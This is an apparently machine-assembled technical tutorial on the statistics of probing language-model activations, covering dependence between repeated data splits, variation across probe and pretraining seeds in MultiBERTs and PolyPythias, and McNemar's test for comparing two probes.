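| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probe for words in the sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
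| Probe for swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |

Assuming that guessing is right half the time, the probe for swapped words was about 90% accurate on random splits and 73% accurate on the new books. The deliberately difficult splits gave accuracies closer to those on the new samples on average, but they underestimated accuracy for one probe and overestimated it for the other, so neither kind of split reliably substitutes for new data.

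One objection is that different books are a different domain, so a probe's accuracy should not be expected to carry over. Søgaard and colleagues reply that users would expect a system to handle these texts. To check how different the new tagging data were, they used a simple classifier based on word frequencies. It could tell the development data from the standard test data with 64% accuracy, and from the new sample with 69%. They give no such figures for the books, where the drop in accuracy was much larger.

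A uniform drop would not affect a comparison of layers, but drops can differ enough to change a ranking. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the final layer of their tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. They did not compare the layers of BERT, but a similar reversal is possible there. Random grouped splits are enough for a claim about text like the corpus, but a claim about English in general needs several corpora. Szymański and Gorman (2020) apply a statistical model to cross-validation results from several datasets to estimate the probability that one tagger beats another or that the two are practically equivalent. Søgaard and colleagues point out that such estimates still depend on the datasets being representative.

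### Why repeated splits are not independent

The standard deviation of scores from ten repeated splits can't be divided by √10 to get a standard error, as it could for ten independent datasets, because the splits reuse the same examples. Two random 80/20 splits share on average 80% of their training examples and 20% of their test examples. In five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, the test sets don't overlap, but any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. If the corpus happens to contain unusually easy sentences, all the scores will be too high, and the spread among them won't reflect this error.

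Nadeau and Bengio derive a correction in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Suppose the scores from J splits each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. Their average then has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), by the formula given earlier for runs that share a fixed choice.

A researcher can't observe σ² directly. The sample variance S², calculated from the J scores, is on average only σ²(1 − ρ), because it misses the variation that all the scores share. Substituting S² into the formula gives

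$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right) S^2$$

The correlation is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that the error on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples are in the training set. The correlation between two splits then comes only from the test examples they share, and equals n_test/(n_train + n_test). The second term becomes n_test/n_train, so the corrected variance is

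$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) \approx \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) S^2$$

For ten random 80/20 splits, the correction raises the factor from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, which multiplies the standard error by √3.5, or about 1.9. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.24 points. With the usual multiplier for ten scores, 2.26, the 95% interval widens from ±0.29 to ±0.54 points. More splits don't help much, because the factor can't fall below 0.25. Only more labelled data can reduce the rest of the error.

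Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 datasets of 300 examples each, drawn from 20,000 letter-recognition examples, and compared each test's results with an estimate of the true error rates. A test that treated repeated splits as independent had a false-positive rate far above the intended 10%. The corrected test usually had a rate close to 10% or slightly below it. Using more than 15 splits barely improved its ability to detect real differences.

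The correction is an approximation, and Nadeau and Bengio note that it can be too large or too small. It is least reliable when a probe has few training examples, because the probe's errors then depend heavily on which examples it gets. Nadeau and Bengio also propose a more cautious method, which divides the data into two halves, runs the repeated-split procedure on each half and uses the difference between the two results to estimate the variance. The researcher repeats this 5 to 10 times, which takes a lot of compute for large networks but is practical for probes on stored activations.

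*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) notes that the popular tests based on repeated splits and cross-validation are not guaranteed to be correct, and derives intervals for cross-validation that become exact as the dataset grows. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) compares methods by simulation because few theoretical results about them exist so far.

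The correction can make the confidence intervals in published probing results much wider. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) probed for whether the code a model was about to write would pass its tests. It used 50 random 80/20 splits and chose the layer and penalty strength using only the training set of each split. The average AUROC was 0.881 ± 0.008, or 0.842 ± 0.010 after removing information about prompt length. If those 95% intervals treat the 50 splits as independent, the correction raises the multiplier on the variance between splits from 0.02 to 0.27. This makes the intervals about 3.7 times wider, or roughly ±0.03 and ±0.04. The advantage over a baseline that uses only prompt length, at 0.657, would remain clear. The 0.039 drop from removing prompt length would be much less certain, although a paired analysis of the same splits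 might still confirm it.

### Seeds that change two things at once

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, and used four seeds to check a result. One probe had to distinguish morally loaded sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, reached about 94% by step 4,000 and stayed near 95% for the rest of the period. Accuracy that close to the ceiling can't show whether the representation is still changing.

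Reblitz-Richardson therefore proposes a second measure, fragility. The researcher trains a probe on a layer's activations, then measures its accuracy on test activations with added random noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and so on. The critical noise is the smallest level at which accuracy falls below 60%. Probes on two layers can both have 95% accuracy while one layer keeps the two classes much further apart, and that layer should tolerate more noise.

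Layers are hard to compare on this measure because activations are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbs them less. At step 36,000, the raw critical noise was 7.1 times higher in late layers than in early ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same size, the ratio stayed near 2 throughout training, and he does not claim that the remaining difference reflects real robustness.

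The four seeds were used on a harder task, in which the two sentences of a pair share a verb and the context decides the moral value. One pair is "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The task has 200 pairs, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The critical noise fell between steps 7,000 and 30,000. To check whether this decline was an accident of one run, Reblitz-Richardson added seeds 43, 44 and 45 to the original seed 42. He decided in advance that the decline would count as real if the four-seed average fell by at least 1.0 and the standard deviation across seeds at both steps was smaller than the fall. The average fell by 2.19, from 4.65 to 2.46, and the standard deviations were 0.84 and 0.28, so the decline met both conditions.

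The rule is lenient because it compares the drop with the standard deviation of single runs instead of the standard error of the difference. If the standard deviation were the same at both steps, a drop just above it would pass at about 1.4 standard errors, even if the four runs were independent. The observed drop is much larger, at about 4.9 standard errors if the runs are independent and about 3.5 with Nadeau and Bengio's correction, although that correction is only a rough guide for a measure that is not an average over test examples. The four-seed average also includes seed 42, the run that prompted the check.

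The raw decline passes the rule and repeats across seeds, but it mostly reflects changes in the size of the activations. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations for this task, the critical noise rose from 4.1 to 5.9 after accuracy leveled off, instead of falling.

It is also unclear where the variation across seeds comes from, because seeds 43 to 45 each set both the data split and the probe's initial weights, while the initial weights for seed 42 were not fixed. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and argues that the decision rule needs only the combined variation, which is reasonable. But a researcher can't use the results to decide whether to collect more sentence pairs or train the probe more carefully. The moral probe reached an average accuracy of 0.70 at step 4,000 with two of the seeds and at step 7,000 with the other two, and either the split or the initialization could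 be responsible. The syntax probe, which ran with a single seed, reached 0.70 at step 6,000. Reblitz-Richardson places the moral task before syntax in the order of learning, but with two of the four seeds the moral probe reached 0.70 later than the syntax probe.

Training a probe for every combination of data split and probe seed (a crossed design) separates the variation due to each. The accuracies below, in percent, are invented.

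| | Probe seed 1 | Probe seed 2 | Probe seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Split B | 80.1 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Split C | 74.0 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |

A study that changed the seed and the split together would produce only three of these nine scores, such as 76.9 for A1, 79.9 for B2 and 74.2 for C3. Their standard deviation is 2.9 points, but the same three scores could come from a table in which only the seeds affected accuracy. In the full table, the standard deviation between seeds within a split is about 0.14 points, while the split averages have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the splits account for nearly all the variation. In general, if W is the average variance between seeds within a split, B is the variance of the split averages and r is the number of seeds, the variance due to the split is approximately B − W/r. Here more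 labelled examples would help, but running more seeds would not.

The three extra seeds took about 50 minutes on a laptop, so a crossed design with all 16 combinations of four splits and four probe seeds would have taken only about four and a half hours.

### Lucky seeds and the best run

The test examples also affect which run looks best. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2024) trained 60,000 image classifiers at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Runs of the same length differed only in their random seed. With the longest training, 64 passes through the data, average accuracy was 94.42% and some seeds exceeded 95%.

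To test whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The network with the highest accuracy on the first half did no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The high scores came almost entirely from a chance match between a network's errors and the particular test images.

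Jordan also derives an estimate of how much the networks' true accuracy varies, meaning their accuracy on unlimited new images from the same source. The calculation starts with the variance of test accuracy across runs and subtracts the variance that would arise if each network's errors on different images were independent:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\text{error on image } i)\right)$$

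The variances are across runs, and n is the number of test images. In the longest training runs, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033. After just 4 passes through the data, the figures were 0.56 and 0.52, so the short runs produced networks that differed in true accuracy. Jordan also found such differences when fine-tuning the large version of BERT, where training is unstable, but not when fine-tuning the smaller version.

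These results are for complete networks, and probes on frozen activations may behave differently. Still, the distinction between short and long training suggests that seed differences may be real in a poorly trained probe and mostly noise in a well-trained one. A researcher can check by saving whether each probe gets each test example right, which is all the data Jordan's formula requires, although an estimate from a handful of seeds will be rough.

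For runs like Jordan's longest ones, the run that scores best of k on validation data would score about the same on new examples as the average run. A report on such runs should give the average and standard deviation over all of them, because the best test score mostly reflects luck with the test set.

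## Retraining the network: variation across pretraining seeds

Changing the pretraining seed takes far more computing than changing the probe seed or the data split, because it means training the whole network again. BERT-Base, a 12-layer language model, is small by current standards, yet each pretraining run took Sellam and colleagues about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Researchers therefore study this source of variation mainly with networks that others have trained from several seeds and released.

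### Collections of networks with different seeds

The MultiBERTs are 25 BERT-Base models that Sellam and colleagues trained with different seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the training text. They trained each model for two million steps on books and the English Wikipedia, and for five of the runs they also released 28 checkpoints from earlier in training.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended Pythia, a family of language models that predict the next token (BERT fills in missing tokens instead). They trained nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (learned weights). With the original run, that makes ten per size. Each run has 154 checkpoints, from the untrained network at step 0 to the final one at step 143,000. The seed again changed both the initial weights and the data. The training software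 shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so the runs differ in the sequences themselves as well as in their order.

A separate group of runs at 160 million parameters varies the two factors separately. According to *pythia 410m seed8*, a model card from EleutherAI, the research group that created Pythia, three of these runs changed only the data order and three changed only the initial weights. EleutherAI also notes that the first data-order run differs from the original 160M model only in its data seed, so the original can serve as an extra run for comparison.

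| Collection | Networks | Runs | What differs between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 | Initial weights and data order |
| PolyPythias | Pythia at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters | 10 per size | Initial weights and data sequences |
| Pythia-160M, data seeds | Pythia at 160M | 3, plus the original | Data order only |
| Pythia-160M, weight seeds | Pythia at 160M | 3, plus the original | Initial weights only |

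van der Wal and colleagues list two other collections. The Mistral project released ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 intermediate checkpoints each. Another group trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters, but has not made them public.

The MultiBERTs give the most precise estimate of the variation for one architecture. With 25 runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation goes from 0.78 to 1.4 times the estimate, compared with 0.69 to 1.8 times for ten runs. PolyPythias is better for testing whether the variation changes with network size or during training. The 160M runs are the only ones in the table that can be used to compare the effects of the initial weights and the data. With four runs per factor, though, the interval goes from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, so only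 a large difference between the two factors would be detectable.

To use a collection, a researcher runs the same sentences through every network and trains a new probe for each layer of each network, using the same data splits. A probe trained on one network does not work on another because the order of the numbers in an activation vector is arbitrary. The 17th number in one network, for example, has no particular counterpart in another.

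Intermediate checkpoints can't replace extra seeds. All 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run share one initialization and one data order, so counting them as independent networks would be pseudo-replication.

### A bias score that depends on the checkpoint

Sellam and colleagues used their collection to study coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. In "The nurse told the patient that he would be back soon", a system has to decide whether "he" is the nurse or the patient. Their system is effectively a probe. They froze BERT and trained a small two-layer network to predict, from BERT's representations of two phrases, whether the phrases refer to the same person. They trained it on the hand-annotated OntoNotes corpus and tested it on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences built from templates that cover 60 occupations, each with male, female and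 neutral pronouns.

They measured accuracy and gender bias. For the bias measure, they scored each of 60 occupations by how the classifier treats male and female pronouns, then correlated those scores with official US statistics on the share of men and women in each occupation. A correlation of 0 means that the classifier's behavior is unrelated to the statistics, and a correlation near 1 means that it follows them closely.

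For each of the 25 checkpoints, they trained five classifiers that differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training examples. Accuracy varied little across checkpoints (62.6 ± 1.2%), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these checkpoints could have concluded that BERT's representations lead to almost no occupational bias or to strong bias, depending on the checkpoint.

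Even the accuracy is stable only by some standards. Its 1.2-point spread across checkpoints is smaller than the binomial standard error from the test set, which is 1.8 points for 62.6% on 720 examples. But the spread is six times the 0.2-point gap between the ELMo layers.

Sellam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the networks, continuing to train all the weights on a new task. On test data that resembled the training data, two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually agreed on 1 to 2 percentage points more of the examples than two from different checkpoints. The gap was much wider on HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on superficial cues when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. On its hardest examples, agreement was 88.3% for models from the same checkpoint and 81.9% for models from different checkpoints, and accuracy varied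 by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Models from different seeds can therefore perform similarly on ordinary test data but very differently on unusual examples, which many probing studies use on purpose.

### Separating the pretraining seed from the classifier seed

The spread in the bias correlation could come from the checkpoints or from the classifiers trained on them. To separate the two, Sellam and colleagues averaged the correlations of the five classifiers trained on each checkpoint. The 25 averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The team then averaged random sets of five drawn from all 125 classifiers, regardless of checkpoint. These averages had a standard deviation of only 0.05, which is how much they would vary if the checkpoint made no difference.

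The additive model turns these two figures into variance components. Let s_M be the standard deviation due to the pretraining seed and s_P the standard deviation due to the classifier seed. The average for one checkpoint contains the full checkpoint deviation and a fifth of the classifier variance:

$$s_M^2 + \frac{s_P^2}{5} = 0.11^2 = 0.0121$$

A random set of five mixes the checkpoints, so averaging reduces both components:

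$$\frac{s_M^2 + s_P^2}{5} = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$$

Multiplying the second equation by five gives s_M² + s_P² = 0.0125. Subtracting the first leaves 0.8 s_P² = 0.0004, so s_P is about 0.02 and s_M is about 0.11.

The estimate of s_P depends heavily on rounding, because it comes from a small difference between two rounded numbers. The published 0.11 could be anywhere from 0.105 to 0.115, and the published 0.05 anywhere from 0.045 to 0.055. Across those ranges, s_P varies from 0 to about 0.07, while s_M stays between 0.10 and 0.12. The pretraining seed therefore accounts for at least about two thirds of the variance of a single run, and probably for nearly all of it. Having only 25 checkpoints adds more uncertainty to s_M than rounding does, and puts its true value between 0.09 and 0.15.

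Sellam and colleagues checked the result by training 25 classifiers on each of five checkpoints. Four of the checkpoints gave similar scores, but the one from seed 1 had a bias correlation of 0.57, against 0.37 for seed 0 (p = 0.009 with the Multi-Bootstrap). They apparently chose to test seed 1 because it stood out, so the p-value is somewhat too low. But averaging 25 classifiers removes nearly all the noise from the classifier seed, so that noise can't explain the gap.

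It is less clear that the gap would hold for other occupations. All 125 classifiers used the same 60 occupations, so if a checkpoint happens to treat a few of them in a way that raises the correlation, every classifier trained on it will probably score high. This would look like a checkpoint effect no matter how many classifiers the researcher trained. The standard error of a correlation of 0.45 from 60 independent data points is about 0.10, almost as large as the spread between checkpoints. Because the checkpoints share their occupations, the choice of occupations would probably contribute less than 0.10 to the spread, but the published figures don't show how much less.

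van der Wal and colleagues also saw large variation between seeds in bias measures, and they suspect that it reflects small and unreliable benchmarks more than real differences in bias. Jordan's method of splitting the test set in half would help to settle the question. If the checkpoints with a high correlation on 30 of the occupations also have a high correlation on the other 30, the difference belongs to the checkpoints and not to a chance match with the test set.

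### Dividing a budget of 25 runs

Suppose a researcher can train 25 classifiers and wants to estimate the average bias correlation for the BERT training procedure. If the researcher trains r classifiers on each of m checkpoints, the first two terms of the additive model give the variance due to the seeds. The standard error is the square root of that variance.

The table gives this standard error for the best estimates of the two components and for the largest s_P that rounding allows.

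| Checkpoints | Classifiers on each | Total runs | SE if s_M = 0.11 and s_P = 0.02 | SE if s_M = 0.10 and s_P = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| 25 | 5 | 125 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

With 25 runs, using every checkpoint once gives about half the standard error of using five checkpoints five times each. The last row is the design that Sellam and colleagues used. Its 100 additional classifiers barely make the average more precise, but they made it possible to estimate s_P.

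The design with one checkpoint is especially misleading because its error doesn't show up in the scores. The 25 scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and dividing by √25 would give a standard error of 0.004, but the true standard error for the procedure is more than 25 times larger.

These standard errors leave out the uncertainty from having only 60 occupations. More checkpoints don't reduce that uncertainty, and a confidence interval for occupations in general has to include it.

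The best division also depends on what a checkpoint costs. If each new network costs c_M and each classifier costs c_P, the number of classifiers per network that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed total cost is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_P} \cdot \frac{s_P^2}{s_M^2}}$$

For released networks, c_M covers only computing the activations, so r is usually below 1 and the researcher should train one classifier on every available network. If the researcher has to pretrain the networks, c_M is much larger. Sellam and colleagues estimate about 1,728 TPU-hours for each pretraining run and 20 GPU-hours for the coreference classifiers on each network, or roughly 4 per classifier. If TPU-hours and GPU-hours are treated as equal, pretraining a network takes about 430 times as much compute as training a classifier, and r is between 4 and 15 for the two sets of variances in the table. Training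 a few classifiers per network is then worth the small amount of extra compute, although the number of networks still limits the precision.

The figures apply to one bias measure, and other scores may behave differently. Part-of-speech accuracy, for example, may depend less on the checkpoint. Training two probes on each of several checkpoints is enough for a first estimate of the variation between checkpoints and between probes on the same checkpoint.

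### Probing results across the Pythia seeds

van der Wal and colleagues ran a probing study on all five sizes of PolyPythias, at many checkpoints. It covered seven tasks: coreference, grammatical relations between words, named entities, part of speech, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. Their probe doesn't take one layer at a time. It first computes a weighted average of the activations from all layers,

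$$h(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l\, h_l(x)$$

and then classifies h(x). Training sets the weights α_l and the probe's own weights together. The study therefore shows how much information a network contains overall and has no layer profile.

They report three measures:

- Macro-F1 is an accuracy-like score that gives rare and common labels equal weight. For each label, it combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe finds.
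- The codelength ratio compares the description length of the labels for the trained network with the description length for the same network before training. Lower values mean that the probe can extract the labels more easily.
- The subspace angle compares the probes for two successive checkpoints of the same run. It ranges from 0° to 90°, and a small angle means that the probes read nearly the same directions.

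Macro-F1 started to improve at around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then stayed level on most tasks, except in the smaller networks. Larger networks scored higher. The codelength ratio settled at around step 10,000. Its final values for syntactic tasks were similar at all sizes, but for tasks that depend on meaning, such as named entities and sentiment, they were 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the networks with more than 100 million parameters. The subspace angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then fell to around 20°.

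van der Wal and colleagues conclude that pretraining is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Their evidence for stable probing scores is a chart of the average over seeds with a band of one standard deviation, and they don't put figures on the width of the band. They do report that the curves for different sizes are highly correlated, at 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. These correlations compare sizes and not seeds. They also cover the whole of training and all seven tasks, so the large rise at the beginning and the differences between tasks would keep them high even if final scores varied by several points from seed to seed. The study supports the claim that every seed learns these properties at about the same time and to roughly the same degree. It can't show whether a gap of 0.2 points between two layers would survive a change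 of seed.

The subspace angle only measures how fast each run is changing, so it doesn't compare seeds directly either. Two runs can have the same angle at every step and still represent part of speech in completely different directions.

Predictions varied more across seeds than average scores did. On multiple-choice science questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured how well the answers of runs with other seeds agreed with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward, although accuracy was similar across seeds. The MultiBERTs also had stable accuracy across seeds but behaved differently on particular examples.

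The exceptions are seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. van der Wal and colleagues standardized each run's final accuracy on four benchmarks within its model size, and only these two runs were more than two standard deviations from the mean. Their training loss also spiked suddenly, and a statistical model of how the weights changed during training identified the same two runs.

A cutoff of two standard deviations can miss failures in a group of ten. If two runs fell equally far below the other eight, they would inflate the standard deviation so much that neither could be more than two standard deviations from the mean. Training loss is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on this comparison. A researcher who probes the 410M models should report results with and without the two runs. The average should include the failed runs if the claim is about what the training recipe produces,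 since the recipe produces failures too. Two failures among ten runs also mean that the scores don't follow a normal distribution, so a plot of every run is more informative than a mean and a standard deviation.

### Findings that move between layers

A result can be stable in one respect and not in another. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia handles words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used 504 sentence pairs for which people had judged how closely the two uses of the word are related. For each layer, they computed the distance between the activations for the two uses and measured how much of the variation in the human judgments this distance explained. They also looked for the attention heads that link "lamb" to "marinated". Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens influence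 the current one.

In the original run of the 14M model, the best layer was layer 3 of 6. It explained 15% of the variation in the human judgments and contained the two heads that mattered most. When Rivière and Trott disabled these heads, the network became worse at separating the meanings, so the heads did contribute to this ability in that network.

They then repeated the analysis of performance and attention on the nine other seeds, at all 154 checkpoints. Performance changed sharply at similar steps in every run, and attention to the informative word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

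The claim that this head develops in layer 3 is therefore true of the original 14M model but wrong for about half of the networks trained by the same procedure. Nine runs are too few to estimate that share precisely. If four of the nine had the head in layer 3, the 95% interval for the true share would go from 14% to 79%.

Averaging layer profiles over seeds can hide this kind of split. If a probe scores 60% at layer 3 and 50% at layer 4 in half the runs, and the reverse in the other half, the average profile is 55% at both layers. This looks like a plateau, although every run has a clear peak. Plotting one curve per checkpoint shows the difference.

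The cause of the split is uncertain. Rivière and Trott describe the nine networks as trained on the same sequence of tokens, in which case only the initial weights could explain it. But according to van der Wal and colleagues, each seed also changed the composition of the training batches. The 160M runs that vary only one factor could show which is responsible, if the same split occurs at that size.

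### Do different seeds learn the same thing?

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of the Pythia runs directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They measured how far two runs differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

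where p and q are the probabilities that the two runs give to each possible token s. The divergence is zero when the runs make identical predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds at each size.

They found four phases. Until about step 16, all runs predict nearly equal probabilities for all tokens, as they did before training. Between steps 16 and 256, they rapidly become more alike, because each learns how common every token is and ignores the context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use the context, each in its own way, and move apart again. After that they slowly become more similar, and larger networks do so faster. The smallest networks end training about as far apart as they began. The runs' predictions get closer to the true distribution of text throughout training, even while the runs move apart.

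The five seeds included seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410M, so the figures for that size probably overstate how much two successful runs differ. The last two phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs, whose released checkpoints start too late in training to show the first two phases.

Runs also agreed more on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on rare tokens and content words such as nouns and verbs. Fehlauer and colleagues didn't train probes, but their results suggest that the pretraining seed might matter most in small networks and for properties that a probe has to read from rare or content words. The attention head moved between layers in the 14M model, the smallest network they studied, so the location of such heads may be more consistent in larger networks.

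Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, asked whether the activations of two MultiBERTs are the same information in a different arrangement. They looked for a mapping that converts the activations of one network into those of the other and that can also run backward, so that no information gets lost. Simple versions of this idea use linear mappings. Ren and colleagues used an invertible neural network, which can also bend and stretch the space. Each of its layers leaves the first part of a vector, a, unchanged and transforms the second part, b:

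$$b' = b \odot \exp(s(a)) + t(a)$$

Here s and t are learned functions, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. Since a passes through unchanged, we can recompute s(a) and t(a) from the output and use them to recover b.

They first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, by passing real BERT activations through an invertible network with random weights and trying to recover the transformation. Their method's result was a distance of 0.006 from the correct one, against 0.14 for the best linear method. This comparison favors their method, because the same kind of network had created the problem. They then applied the method to the 25 MultiBERTs. Earlier layers matched better across seeds than later ones, and attention weights matched better than activations.

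Whether two networks match in this sense has a limited bearing on probes. If the activations in one network are an invertible linear transformation of those in the other, so that y = Ax, then a linear probe with weights w on x has an exact counterpart on y with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw, because

$$\left((A^{-1})^\top w\right) \cdot (Ax) = w \cdot x$$

The two probes make the same predictions, so apart from the effects of the penalty and incomplete training, a linear probe should score the same on both networks. A curved mapping, however, can turn two classes that a plane separates into two that no plane separates. A linear probe would then score differently on the two networks even though they contain the same information.

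If later layers vary more across pretraining seeds, their error bars on a layer profile should be wider. Researchers should estimate the variance due to the pretraining seed separately for each layer, because an estimate from an early layer could be too small for a late one. Ren and colleagues measured the mismatch between activations, not the spread of probe scores, so this possibility still needs to be checked for probes. They advise interpretability researchers to test whether representations match across seeds before analyzing one network in detail, and to use several networks if the representations don't match.

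### When only one checkpoint exists

Most large language models are pretrained only once, and a single network gives no information about s_M. A researcher can still make a precise claim about the released model, which is often what matters, for instance when the goal is to monitor or explain a model that people use.

With only one checkpoint, a researcher can still calculate how stable a result would have to be across pretraining seeds to support a claim about the training procedure. Suppose one layer beats another by d points in that checkpoint, and let s_D be the standard deviation of that gap across pretraining seeds. If the gaps were normally distributed with mean zero, a gap of at least d in either direction would occur in less than 5% of runs only if s_D were below d/1.96. In the ELMo example, the 3.8-point gain from layer 0 to layer 1 would count as significant for the procedure if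 s_D were below 1.9 points. The 0.2-point gap between layers 1 and 2 would need an s_D below 0.1 points. The real thresholds would be lower, because this calculation ignores all other sources of error. A single ELMo is not enough to estimate s_D, but it is much easier to believe that s_D is below 1.9 than that it is below 0.1.

An outside estimate can strengthen this argument. A researcher studying a large Pythia model could measure the variation between seeds at 160M and 410M parameters and assume that the large model varies about as much. The results of Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that predictions vary less in larger networks, but their largest network had 410M parameters, so applying this trend to a model with billions is a large extrapolation. The estimate also has to come from the same task and the same kind of probe, since accuracy and the bias correlation behaved so differently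 in the same 25 BERTs.

A finding can also be tested on models from different developers. These have different seeds, so a result that holds in five of them is unlikely to be an accident of one. Because they also differ in architecture and data, the result supports a claim about language models of that general kind but gives little information about how much models trained with the same recipe vary. Rivière and Trott repeated their analysis on the other 14M seeds and on the 410M model, where they found attention heads that responded to the informative word in a wider range of sentences. The 410M model gives information about the effect of size, but finding that the head's location was unstable required the other seeds.

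A single checkpoint can also be unusual. The original BERT, which thousands of papers report on, scored higher than all 25 MultiBERTs on a standard benchmark that tests whether two questions mean the same thing. It scored lower than all of them on SQuAD, a reading test. Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce its results on all tasks with one set of training settings. Their recipe differed in several details, including the version of the training text and the number of steps, so the recipe as well as the seed may explain the differences in scores.

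When one side of a comparison has many seeds and the other has a single checkpoint, Sellam and colleagues recommend treating the single score as a fixed number and reporting where it falls in the distribution of the others. A researcher can then say, for example, that the original BERT scores below the range of the retrained ones, but not that one procedure is better than the other, because a single score can't be used to estimate how much its own procedure varies.

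## Comparing two layers or two models

A test that compares two layers or two models has to resample whatever the claim generalizes over, and that depends on whether the claim is about an artifact or a procedure.

| Claim | What has to vary | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| These two trained probes differ in accuracy | Test examples | McNemar's test, paired bootstrap |
| Two layers of this checkpoint differ for this kind of probe | Test examples and probe seeds | Paired bootstrap over both |
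| Two layers differ in networks trained with this recipe | Test examples and checkpoints | Paired Multi-Bootstrap, or a test over checkpoints if there are few |
| Two training recipes give different probe scores | Test examples and each recipe's checkpoints | Unpaired Multi-Bootstrap |

### Two trained probes on one checkpoint

Suppose a researcher trains one probe on each of two layers and scores both on the same 1,000 test items. Probe A gets 900 right and probe B gets 888. Both probes are right on 870 items and both are wrong on 82. Only A is right on 30 items, and only B on 18.

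McNemar's test uses just the 48 items on which one probe is right and the other wrong, because the other 952 don't favor either probe. If the probes had the same true accuracy, each of the 48 would be equally likely to favor A or B, like a coin toss. With b items that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-18)^2}{48} = 3.0$$

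Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives p = 0.083. The 1.2-point difference is not significant at the 5% level.

An exact version of the test adds up coin-toss probabilities instead of using the approximation. The chance of 18 or fewer heads in 48 tosses is 0.056, and doubling it gives p = 0.111. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of exactly 18 heads, 0.026, which gives 0.085. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact test's false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never 5.4%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, and the test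 was almost as good as the approximate one at detecting real differences. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the approximate or mid-p test, and advise against the exact test and the version with a continuity correction, which some textbooks include.

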